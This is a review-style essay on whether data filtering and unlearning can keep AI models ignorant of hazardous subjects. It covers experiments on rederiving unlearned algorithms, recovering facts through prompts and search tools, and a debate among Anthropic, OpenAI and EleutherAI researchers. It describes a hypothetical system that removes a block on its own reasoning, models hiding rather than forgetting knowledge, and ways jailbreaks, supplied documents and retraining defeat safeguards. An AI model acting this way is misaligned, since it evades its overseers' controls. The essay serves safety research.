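The idea of an AI that avoids one subject predates today's language models. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, imagined a system that predicts everything very well except the contents of one basement. Most facts are connected to many others, so a system that has to predict the house's electricity bill and deliveries would do better if it knew what was in the basement. Yudkowsky expected simple solutions to fail because the system would build something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but did the same job.

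His other example was an excellent mathematician that never learns whether 333 is a prime number. It would have to avoid adding up the digits, because they come to 9, and any number whose digits add up to 9 is divisible by 9. It would also have trouble if someone asked it to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, because the answer is 333.

Yudkowsky thought that people with a practical reason for such an exclusion probably wouldn't need both total ignorance of the basement and the best possible predictions about everything else. The same is true of a developer who filters out virology and can accept a model that is slightly worse at biology and still knows a little about viruses.

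In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) called for more research on powerful AI systems that don't model people. Suppose such a system designs a city's transport network and people then inspect the plan. If the system knows a lot about people, it may have found a plan that merely looks good to them. Their approval is better evidence that the plan is good if the system knows only about transport. A system with no model of human psychology would also find it harder to manipulate anyone.

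Kumar and Garrabrant themselves listed difficulties with keeping an AI from learning about people. A transport network serves people, so it is hard to describe the task without describing them. Abstract puzzles carry information about whoever designed them. It is also unclear how to make good use of a system that knows nothing about what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Developers of language models have since done the opposite and trained them on human text.

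STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The model's developers would then inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. The proposal warned that a model could stay within its permitted subjects and still build a second model that went beyond them. It also conceded that a system confined to science would be much less useful and couldn't help with research on making AI safe for people.

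In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote a list of principles for building a limited AI as part of a work of fiction. Another forum user reposted it as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Two of the principles limit what the AI reasons about. Under "domaining", the system should learn only what it needs for its task and do most of its thinking inside one subject at a time, because many of the threats come from reasoning across subjects. For instance, it shouldn't think about its operators while it designs a molecular tool. Under "behaviorism", it shouldn't model other minds in predictive detail at all. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, the post that announced the list, Yudkowsky said that ideas at this level had always seemed easy to propose and harder to solve.

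A later forum post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, argues that a capable enough system would undo such a restriction. In its scenario, the system notices that its thinking always stalls at the same point. It can't tell whether its makers or an adversary put the block there, so it removes the block to be safe. The scenario is hypothetical, and it concerns a system far beyond today's that has been blocked from thinking about a subject. A model trained on filtered data has no such block, but it may work out the missing knowledge by reasoning, even if it isn't trying to get around a restriction.

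### Unlearning twenty algorithms

Zhao and colleagues tested fairly directly whether a model can reinvent knowledge it has lost. They chose 20 classic algorithms (step-by-step methods for solving computing problems) and made three small open-weight models unlearn them one at a time. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct have 4 billion parameters each, but only the Thinking model produces long written reasoning. Gemma-4-12B has 12 billion parameters and also reasons in writing.

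For each question about the target algorithm, the model wrote a group of answers. The judge model described earlier gave a reward of 1 to those that were readable and gave nothing away, and 0 to the rest. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two answers in a group of eight earn the reward, each of them has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the other six about −0.58. In early attempts, nearly every answer disclosed something. All the rewards in a group were then zero, and so were all the advantages, which left training with nothing to work on. The researchers therefore began by fine-tuning the models on examples of refusals.

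A model that first learns to refuse may then hide an algorithm rather than forget it. Zhao and colleagues trained only on conceptual questions about the algorithms and left out the programming tasks they later used for testing, so that the refusals wouldn't spread to those tasks. After unlearning, 90% to 96% of the models' answers to new questions, including the written reasoning, revealed nothing about the target algorithm.

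The researchers then gave each model a programming problem that called for the missing algorithm. The model could run code as it worked, and its program had to pass a set of tests within a time limit chosen so that slower methods would fail. After a failed submission, the same unlearned model reviewed the attempt, suggested what had gone wrong, and tried again. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: the problem alone, a high-level hint about the approach, and a step-by-step explanation in words.

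Even from the problem alone, the model can learn that a solution of a certain speed exists, because the problem specifies how fast the solution has to be. The original inventors had to find out for themselves that such a solution was possible.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, how many of the 20 algorithms the model recovered at least once.

| Model | No hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step explanation |
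|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% (6) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

Before unlearning, the two reasoning models could solve almost all of the problems. Afterwards, there were nine algorithms, mostly harder ones, that no model recovered without a hint. Luogu, a Chinese programming site, rates problems by difficulty. All 11 of the recovered algorithms were among the 12 whose standard problems it rates at level 2 or 3. No model recovered any of the six rated at levels 4 to 7.

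A high-level hint helped each model recover three more algorithms, and at least one model recovered five of the missing nine. The models recovered four algorithms only after they got the full explanation. So a rough idea of the solution helps, but much less than the full explanation does.

Moore's voting algorithm, one of the nine, shows that a short algorithm can be hard to discover. It finds the item that makes up more than half of a list in a single pass, while remembering only one candidate and one count. The count goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't. When the count is zero, the next item becomes the candidate. For the list A, B, A, A, C, the method ends with A. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never found this method in 128 attempts, or in another 128 with a high-level hint. It succeeded every time when the method was explained, so it could easily write the program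 once it had the idea.

Getting the models to persist didn't give them the missing ideas either. Without a reviewer, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote less and less after each failure, and in some cases the models gave up or attributed their failures to the testing software. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate was 20.5% without a reviewer, 30.1% when it reviewed its own work and 36.6% when a stronger model did. But it recovered ten algorithms in each case, so the reviewer helped it more consistently find solutions it could already find occasionally.

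Zhao and colleagues also tried a much milder intervention. They left the weights alone and only stopped the model from writing the algorithm's name. They could do this with larger models too, and tested four reasoning models of up to 31 billion parameters. On average, the success rate fell by 23.2 percentage points. The range of algorithms the models could solve shrank far less. They solved 79 of the 80 combinations of model and algorithm at least once before the change, and 74 after it. Success fell sharply on three of the harder algorithms and hardly at all on simple ones such as Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. Much of these models' apparent problem-solving seems to begin with recalling the algorithm's name.

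### Why Dijkstra's algorithm came back and Strassen's didn't

Two of the algorithms show what makes an idea easy or hard to find again. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other point, provided that no link has a negative length. Suppose the starting point A has a link of length 4 to B and one of length 1 to C, and a link of length 2 joins C to B. The algorithm goes as follows:

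1. Write down the best distance found so far to each point: 4 for B and 1 for C.
2. Take the closest point not yet settled and mark its distance as final. This is C, at 1. Any other route to C would have to leave A through B, which is already further away.
3. See whether the new point offers a shorter way to the others. Going through C gets to B in 3, so replace the 4.
4. Repeat until every distance is final.

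For N points, the method takes N steps, and each step checks at most N points, so the work grows as N². A programmer who has never seen the method could work it out in stages. They could start by trying every route, which is slow but gives the right answers, then notice which work is wasted and cut it, testing each improvement on its own. In one successful run, Qwen3-4B-Thinking arrived at something like Dijkstra's algorithm in the eleventh round, after the reviewer had corrected several mistakes. In another run, it stayed with slower methods and failed.

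Strassen's algorithm multiplies matrices, which are square tables of numbers. To multiply two tables with two rows and two columns, the ordinary method adds up pairs of products:

top right entry of the answer = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

There are four entries with two products each, so the method needs eight multiplications. Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his products are

P = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and Q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

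Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the same top right entry, because the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. Five more products, each just as odd on its own, give the other entries, and some of them are used in more than one.

Saving one multiplication in eight matters because a large table can be divided into four blocks, each of those into four more, and so on, with the saving repeated at every level. A table with 1,024 rows has ten levels, so the method needs only (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%, of the usual multiplications.

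The trick is easy to confirm with a few lines of algebra but hard to find, because nothing in the ordinary method suggests that eight products are more than necessary, and finding three of the seven products doesn't make the program any faster. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Dijkstra: no hint | Dijkstra: high-level hint | Dijkstra: explanation | Strassen: no hint | Strassen: high-level hint | Strassen: explanation |
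|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 55.5 | 70.3 | 85.9 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 8.6 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 88.3 | 95.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 88.3 |

Gemma could turn an explanation of Strassen's method into a working program nearly nine times out of ten, but it never produced the method on its own. A hazardous subject presumably contains some knowledge that a competent person can reach by steady improvement and some that took an unexpected idea. Removing text about the subject would do little to stop a model from working out the first kind, but more to stop it from working out the second.

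### How far to trust the recovery rates

Some of the success with Dijkstra's algorithm may have come from memory, so the comparison with Strassen's isn't entirely fair. Dijkstra's was the least forgotten of the 20 algorithms in all three models. Between 18% and 28% of the answers about it still revealed some knowledge of it, compared with 0% to 6% for Strassen's.

Leftover knowledge generally inflates recovery rates. A model that has only learned not to talk about an algorithm can still use it in a program, and the test would count that as reinvention. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what these models could invent.

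The measured forgetting doesn't settle how much this matters. None of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers about Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, revealed any knowledge of it, yet the model later recovered the algorithm in 96.1% of attempts. The algorithm is simple enough that the model may have worked it out, or the questions may have failed to detect what it still knew.

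Some results also suggest an error in the other direction. If unlearning had removed only the idea of an algorithm, a full explanation should have restored it. But even with the explanation, the models recovered Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every link in a network once, in only 5% to 19% of attempts. Unlearning may have damaged their ability to work on that problem as well as their memory of the algorithm. The damage to Gemma was sometimes much broader. Its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 53.3% after it unlearned one algorithm and to 45.6% after another. Gemma recovered neither algorithm without the explanation. The Qwen models also failed on these two, but their mathematical ability was nearly intact, so broader damage can't be the whole reason.

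The models were also small. Training a model to reason seems to have mattered more than size, since the Qwen model trained to reason succeeded more than four times as often as the other, which has the same number of parameters. The larger models took part only in the test with forbidden names, so the experiment doesn't show what a strong reasoner would do after unlearning, and the upper limit for a model with 4 billion parameters may not apply to a frontier model.

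A model trained only on text from before a discovery would make for a cleaner test, because no knowledge would have to be removed from it. Zhao and colleagues considered the equivalent for algorithms, training a new model without them, but ruled it out as far too expensive. Historical text is also much scarcer than modern text, so the model would probably be weak and might fail to make the discovery for that reason alone. If it succeeded, researchers would have to make sure that no misdated later document in the training data contained the answer.

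### Deducing a fact from the facts around it

The same problem exists on a smaller scale when a developer wants to remove a single fact. Suppose a model should forget that Anna and Ben are siblings. If it still knows that Carla is Anna's mother and that Carla is Ben's mother, it can work out in one step that they are siblings, so the developer has to remove one of those two facts as well. If the model also knows who their father is, the developer has to break that second route too. If there are ten routes with no facts in common, the developer has to remove at least ten other facts. Wu and colleagues call the goal of leaving a model with no such route "deep unlearning".

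This does little harm in a family tree. In a subject like virology, the supporting facts are ordinary biology, and a developer who removed enough of them to block every deduction would make the model bad at biology. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that weakening supporting facts without removing them may not be enough to block the deductions.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built a benchmark around indirect questions. They had three models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, unlearn facts by six different methods. They then asked about each fact directly and in six roundabout ways. If the fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, a roundabout question asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. For each type of question they computed

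forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

A model that goes from 80% to 20% has a forget quality of 75%. A negative figure means that it got better.

The table gives the results, in per cent, for two methods described earlier, NPO and RMU, on three of the six types of indirect question. Chain questions are like the one about Louis Joseph. Backward questions require the model to infer from a false consequence that the premise must also be false. Elimination questions require it to rule out the alternatives.

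| Model and method | Direct | Chain | Backward | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 10.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, NPO | 28.4 | 25.3 | 51.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, RMU | 17.7 | 21.5 | 31.1 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, NPO | 58.9 | 65.9 | 41.8 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, RMU | 50.7 | 49.4 | 33.6 | 29.5 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that tests with only direct and chain questions can greatly overestimate unlearning. Their figures support this for particular cases, such as NPO on the smallest model, but show only a weak tendency overall. On average, the six indirect types of question showed less forgetting than the direct questions in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and method. At least one indirect type showed less forgetting in 17 of the 18, but the lowest of six varying numbers will usually be below a seventh by chance.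 Individual figures can also be strange. For example, after unlearning by one method, the smallest model's accuracy on one type of question rose by 55% relative to its earlier score.

The chain questions also detect something a little different from rederivation. To get from Louis Joseph to Europe, a model has to go through France, the fact it was supposed to lose. If that fact were gone, the model could only guess or remember the continent separately. A correct answer therefore suggests that the fact is still in the weights and that an indirect question can reach it, much as Deeb and Roger's retraining did. Deep unlearning addresses the opposite case, in which the fact is gone but can be inferred from related facts. A developer needs to test for both, because a better method of removal would fix the first problem but not the second.

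### New discoveries by AI systems

Testing models on unsolved problems avoids the problem of leftover knowledge, since no training text contains the answer. Zhao and colleagues cite two earlier systems built on language models, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, that found better algorithms than the best human designs for selected tasks. They leave open whether such systems could make foundational discoveries rather than incremental improvements, and conclude from their own experiment that current models have limited ability to make such discoveries.

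That judgement about frontier models goes further than an experiment on small models can support. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve found algorithms that no text contained, so no model could have recalled them. This weakens the claim that language models can't invent, at least for problems of this kind.

But algorithms and mathematics are about the most favourable cases there are. A computer can run and time a new algorithm without anyone's help. A proof needs no measurements, so everything the model has to start from can be in its training text. The model can also check each step as it writes it, which in the earlier ten-step example reduces the number of attempts from 10 billion to 100. Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step, can then confirm the whole proof without a person reading it. Failed attempts use only computing time, and a developer can run many at once.

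The models behind FunSearch and AlphaEvolve were presumably also trained on the literature around their problems. Filtering out a subject often removes some related material as well, so a filtered model would have less relevant knowledge from which to work out the missing ideas.

Biology offers few of these advantages. A model may reason its way to several plausible accounts of how a virus behaves, but it takes laboratory experiments to find out which is right. An experiment can take weeks, and if it fails, it may not be clear which step went wrong. Better reasoning would reduce the number of experiments, perhaps by a lot, but someone would still have to take the measurements unless the model could look them up.

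Offensive hacking is much closer to mathematics. Most of the relevant facts are in the software itself, which the model can read, and the model can try an attack in a test environment and see within seconds whether it worked. Hacking also relies on general programming skill, which is one of the main things people want from a model. As models get better at reasoning, a filter on hacking text will therefore probably stop working sooner than a filter on virology.

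## Using documents and search tools in place of missing knowledge

A model that never learned a subject and can't work it out may still be able to read about it. Language models can use information in a prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. For example, a user can paste in the rules of a newly invented board game and ask which moves are legal. A model trained without medicine could answer a question about a drug dose if the user included the drug's leaflet. If the model has a search tool, it may find the leaflet itself.

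### Putting removed knowledge back in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that because of this ability, unlearning can't control what a model does on its own. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which a model can build from the axioms. Their example has six axioms and three theorems:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
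- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose a developer wants a model that can't reason about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, and ears, eyes and tails for cats. A user can then restore the concept by writing that a tiger is a big, striped cat. If M is the original model and M′ is the model after unlearning, then with the right prompt

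M′(prompt + question) ≈ M(question)

Better unlearning wouldn't help, because even perfect unlearning would only produce a model equivalent to one never trained on text about tigers. The same sentence would work on that model too, so the argument applies equally to data filtering.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Even a refusal can help a malicious user by confirming that a particular recipe is dangerous. They call for a way to limit what a model can reason about regardless of the prompt, but they don't have one.

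The tiger is an easy case because one sentence restores everything the developer removed. The person who writes that sentence already knows what a tiger is. Restoring a subject like virology would take many documents, so it matters how well a model can use them and how much that helps someone who could read them without the model.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their *Deep Ignorance* models could use a text on the removed subject. They had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the forget set. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions with and without the abstracts.

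Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at finding the answer even when the supplied text contained it, so it addresses a weakness that filtering does not. But no defence held when the researchers combined further training with the supplied text.

This reading test was easy because each answer was in a short passage and the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had read it. The results show that a filtered model can read about the missing subject, but they are weaker evidence that it could use a large collection of papers the way a virologist would.

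### Learning from unfamiliar texts

Models do much worse when they have to learn something complicated from a text. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 texts containing knowledge that was unlikely to be in models' training data, such as the legal system of an invented country. The experts also wrote 1,899 tasks based on the texts. Without the texts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. With them, the best of ten leading models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%. In most failed answers, the model ignored or misapplied something in the text, and models did worse as the texts got longer.

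The scoring may make these results look worse than they are. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each criterion independently would solve about 17% of the tasks (0.9 to the power of 16.6), so a score of 17% could come from answers that are mostly right. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better.

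A model can also do worse when it has to search for the right text. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter coding model on programming interfaces that were new to it. The model solved 71.4% of the tasks when the researchers gave it the right documentation, but only 51.0% when an automatic search chose five passages from a larger collection. The model lost accuracy even when the search found the right interface, perhaps because the other passages distracted it.

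*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested 11 search agents, models that plan and carry out their own searches. Its 335 questions depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days, too recently for the models to have learned them. Each model answered less than 2% of the questions correctly without tools and between 28.0% and 43.2% with search. On BrowseComp, an older test with many answers that models already know, the same agents scored between 51.4% and 77.3%. Each agent scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new test, although people found the two equally hard, solving 30% of the old questions and 31% of the new ones.

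The researchers also report that more than half of the agents' search queries started from the model's own guesses instead of something it had found. When agents found a document that supported the right answer, they used it less than a third of the time. In another test, the researchers removed every document that supported the answer, and the average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when the models answered from memory without searching.

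So a model seems to search better when it already knows something about the answer. But it can still do useful research without that knowledge, since eight of the 11 agents beat the human score of 31% on the new questions. These agents lacked only particular facts, whereas a model filtered for virology would also lack much of the background that helps a searcher choose a query or recognise a useful paper.

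The model would need that background because it can't read everything at once. The biology forget set that O'Brien and colleagues used contains about 150 million tokens, while the agents in *LiveBrowseComp* could hold at most 256,000 at a time, roughly one six-hundredth of that.

The closest test of a subject that a model knows poorly comes from nuclear fusion. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) asked Gemma 4, a fairly small model, 250 questions about fusion by compressing a fuel pellet. Its average score was 34.7 from memory, 48.5 with one research tool and 49.4 with another. These were large gains, but Gemma still scored below the four best models. Research tools helped GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, very little. Documents therefore made up for part of Gemma's disadvantage, and weaker reasoning probably explains some of the rest.

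None of these experiments compares two large models that differ only in whether they learned the subject. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that human experts are better than non-experts at searching the web for information in their field. They think the same may be true of models, but know of no direct test in large ones.

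### What a person with a search engine gains

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues thought that this weakness of filtering might not matter much. They reasoned that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool without the model, so the model probably adds little.

Two studies from 2026 measured how much models help novices in biology, with different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that experts had tried. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices weren't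 getting all the help available.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Access to models did not help novices complete the main sequence of tasks, though so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Access did help them grow cells in culture with fewer attempts and in less time. One would expect this contrast with Zhang's result if models help more with analysis than with manual skill.

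The first study is evidence against the claim that a model adds little to a search engine. But neither study tested a model that lacked knowledge of the subject, so some of the help may have come from knowledge that filtering would have removed.

By autumn 2026, O'Brien had withdrawn the 2025 argument. He thought he had based it too much on the chatbots of the time, which mainly answered questions, and hadn't anticipated agents that do the work. He already knows how to program, yet he gets a lot of help from agents that run his experiments day and night. Someone who already has the papers on a hazardous subject might similarly benefit from a model that can read them, plan from them and carry out the parts that need only a computer.

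O'Brien's experience undermines the 2025 argument, which assumed that a model with a search tool mainly offers access to text. A filtered model can still plan, write programs and analyse data, and its help with these tasks should grow as models improve. But O'Brien is only one person, and his agents learned programming thoroughly in training. His experience doesn't show that a model could help as much in a subject it knows only from documents, and the tests of search agents suggest that it would help less.

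### Training a model not to use what it finds

O'Brien now wants developers of open-weight models to look for ways to stop a model from reasoning about a hazardous subject even when the user supplies the text. Shumailov and colleagues called for much the same thing in 2024. O'Brien thinks this needs new science, and that aggressive filtering will work only for a time as models improve. Casper and colleagues say no existing safeguard against supplied text also resists further training.

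In an early attempt with harmless material, Chen, Liu and colleagues (*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, 2026) used several unlearning methods, including NPO, to make small models forget facts about famous people or the Harry Potter books. They then gave the models search tools. The table shows how much of the forgotten material appeared in a 4-billion-parameter model's answers (lower is better).

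| Model | Famous people | Harry Potter books |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no tools | 57.7 | 37.9 |
| Original, with tools | 74.6 | 43.3 |
| After NPO, no tools | 44.6 | 9.7 |
| After NPO, with tools | 68.6 | 29.8 |
| After NPO and training against such searches, with tools | 47.5 | 15.8 |

Tools cut the effect of unlearning by about half. The unlearning method NPO lowered the score for famous people by 13.1 points without tools and 6.0 points with them. It lowered the score for the books by 28.2 points without tools and 13.5 points with them. With tools, the unlearned model revealed more about the famous people than the original model did from memory. Unlearned models also generally used their tools more often on questions about the forgotten material.

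The last row shows the effect of a second stage of training, in which the model practised answering questions with simulated tools. A judge model scored each whole attempt, including the searches. On questions about the forgotten material, the model earned 1 point for refusing or giving an uninformative answer, lost half a point for searching for the material without exposing it, and lost 2 points for revealing the answer. On other questions, it earned points for using its tools well, so that it wouldn't just stop searching.

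This second stage removed most of what the tools had restored. It also modestly lowered the model's score, with tools, on facts close to the forgotten ones, from 60.6 to 55.8 for famous people and from 56.7 to 55.1 for the books.

Doing the same for a whole subject would be much harder, because the training needs a judge that can tell when a search is aimed at the forgotten material, which is easier for a named person than for virology. The training also works largely by rewarding refusals. Chen, Liu and colleagues assume an adversary who chooses the prompts and tools but doesn't train the model further, though anyone with the weights could do so.

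### Supplying the documents to vetted users

A company that hosts its model could benefit from the model's ability to use supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model on filtered data, keeping the hazardous documents in a separate database, and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. GRAM's removable modules also restrict a subject to vetted users, but here the weights would never contain the hazardous knowledge, so someone who stole them would still have to find the documents. The company could also give a vaccine researcher access to only part of the database.

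*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained to rely on supplied evidence instead of recalling facts. When the models answered questions using passages from Wikipedia, their advantage over ordinary models was largest where the search had missed the passage they needed, possibly because they were less likely to guess from memory.

Under this arrangement, vetted researchers would probably get a less capable assistant. Gemma's results on fusion suggest that documents only partly make up for a weak grasp of a subject, and the low scores on *CL-bench* show that models often misuse unfamiliar texts. The company would still need classifiers, because many relevant papers are public and an unvetted user could paste one into the prompt.

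## What developers have found in practice, and the cost to nearby subjects

Most of the filtering experiments described so far used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of much larger models have also filtered their training data, but they have published little about the results. Stella Biderman runs EleutherAI, the nonprofit lab that helped produce *Deep Ignorance*. She told Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, that these companies have the resources to study how well filtering works but keep their pretraining secret, partly because of competition and partly because of copyright risks.

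### Anthropic's account and O'Brien's reply

Early in 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that filtering's main attraction is that a model can't help with a subject it doesn't know, even if someone jailbreaks it or steals its weights. But when Anthropic removed only text directly related to these weapons, the models' abilities in those subjects fell relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Anthropic wasn't sure the lower risk would justify that loss.

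Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering too, but did not get enough assurance from it. It preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new attack.

Wei gave no figures. The only figures Anthropic has published come from the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, who presented a one-third reduction in a model's advantage over guessing as a good result. Some readers wondered what had changed since then. Possibly nothing had, because the reduction was 2.9 percentage points, which someone else could fairly call small. Nobody outside the company knows whether Wei was describing the same experiments or later ones.

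Kyle O'Brien, a lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but thought it left out too much to be evidence for or against filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or several stages of screening, and whether it had tested the models with textbook questions or with longer tasks designed by experts. He also asked whether it had run the broader experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

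His question about replacement text could matter most for how much scientific knowledge the model loses. If a developer replaces the removed documents with general web text, the model reads less biology overall and gets worse at it, and the developer may conclude that dangerous and harmless biology can't be separated. O'Brien said the extra general biology text his team added prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

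Even with all these details, the two sides might still disagree, because they judge filters by different standards. O'Brien compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Anthropic wants to keep a model below a fixed level of danger, which its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use such weapons. A small model may never reach that level, even without a filter. A frontier model could lose half of what it knows about the subject and still exceed that level. So filtering could work as well as O'Brien found and still be too weak for Anthropic's purpose.

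Experiments at several model sizes would help settle this. O'Brien said that EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to run them but lacked the computing power. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assumed, pretraining one of the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $90,000. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would cost about 100 times as much, or $9 million, and each comparison needs at least two models.

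### One model for most users and another for specialists

O'Brien also suggested a way to avoid much of the trade-off. He reasoned that relatively few scientists may need advanced knowledge of a subject like virology, while the risk of misuse may come mainly from the general public. A developer could then:

1. Pretrain one model on filtered data.
2. Fine-tune a copy of it in the usual way and offer it to the general public, which he put at more than 99% of users. It might know enough biology for someone in the first year of a doctorate.
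3. Train another copy on the text that the filter removed, along with any other sensitive material, and then fine-tune that copy too.
4. Offer the second copy only to people who register in advance, such as professional biologists.

Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is similar, but Fable 5 still has the restricted knowledge, so a jailbreak could expose it. In O'Brien's arrangement, someone who jailbroke or stole the public model would find much less of that knowledge.

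Step 3 depends on relearning, which should cost the developer a small fraction of what pretraining did. The developer would still have to fine-tune, test and protect two sets of weights, and make many improvements twice.

However, the proposal doesn't fully answer Wei. If a narrow filter has little effect, the public model will still contain too much of the knowledge the filter was meant to exclude. If a broad filter is necessary, more than 99% of users will get a model that is worse at biology and chemistry. A chemistry teacher or a nurse could notice the difference, though most users might not.

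A participant in the same discussion objected that the safeguards needed to stop a filtered model from looking the subject up would also protect an unfiltered one, making the filter unnecessary. But safeguards sometimes fail, and the filter still helps when they do, because the attacker reaches a model that knows less. O'Brien accepted that the trade-off is debatable for hosted models, which have other protection, but thought the case for filtering was stronger for open-weight models.

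### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Another participant said that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related text out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. The participant said the company hoped to keep the model below the level that requires its stricter "ASL-3" protections, but the model did not end up clearly below it. Anthropic's report on those protections supports this description of the outcome. The company had not determined that Opus 4 needed the protections but could not rule it out, so it applied them as a precaution. The report does not confirm that Anthropic filtered the data for this purpose. The measures it lists against misuse include classifiers, monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted users, but not data filtering.

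The model's test results are also inconclusive. Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 4 that the model did better than human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. But on two longer virology tasks, Opus 4 did substantially better than Sonnet 3.7, mainly on the parts that required design.

A filter could produce this pattern by removing facts while the model's general skill at design kept improving. But the one-question difference is weak evidence, because people graded the answers by hand and Anthropic considers the scores unreliable. Opus 4 also did slightly better than Sonnet 3.7 on a multiple-choice virology exam, where a filter on facts should have lowered its score. These tests compare two different models, so they couldn't isolate the effect of a filter even if everyone agreed that there was one.

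OpenAI has confirmed that it filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Goldman quotes the model card, which says that OpenAI removed harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, "by reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. OpenAI had therefore already used such a filter on one of its main commercial models and chose to use it again, which is some evidence that the company found any harm to the rest of the model acceptable. Showing that the filter removed much would take a comparison with an unfiltered version.

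In April 2026, Anthropic tried to hold back a different subject, cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the company experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's cybersecurity abilities without reducing its others. The results look promising at first. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 improved a great deal at coding, and its score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. It also improved at reasoning about biological molecules. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi judged its cybersecurity abilities to be similar to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

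Opus 4.7's cybersecurity skill stayed about level while its skill in nearby subjects improved. But without a normally trained version of the model to compare it with, we can't know how much its cybersecurity skill would otherwise have grown. Anthropic still added classifiers to block high-risk requests, which suggests it didn't think the training had removed the danger.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

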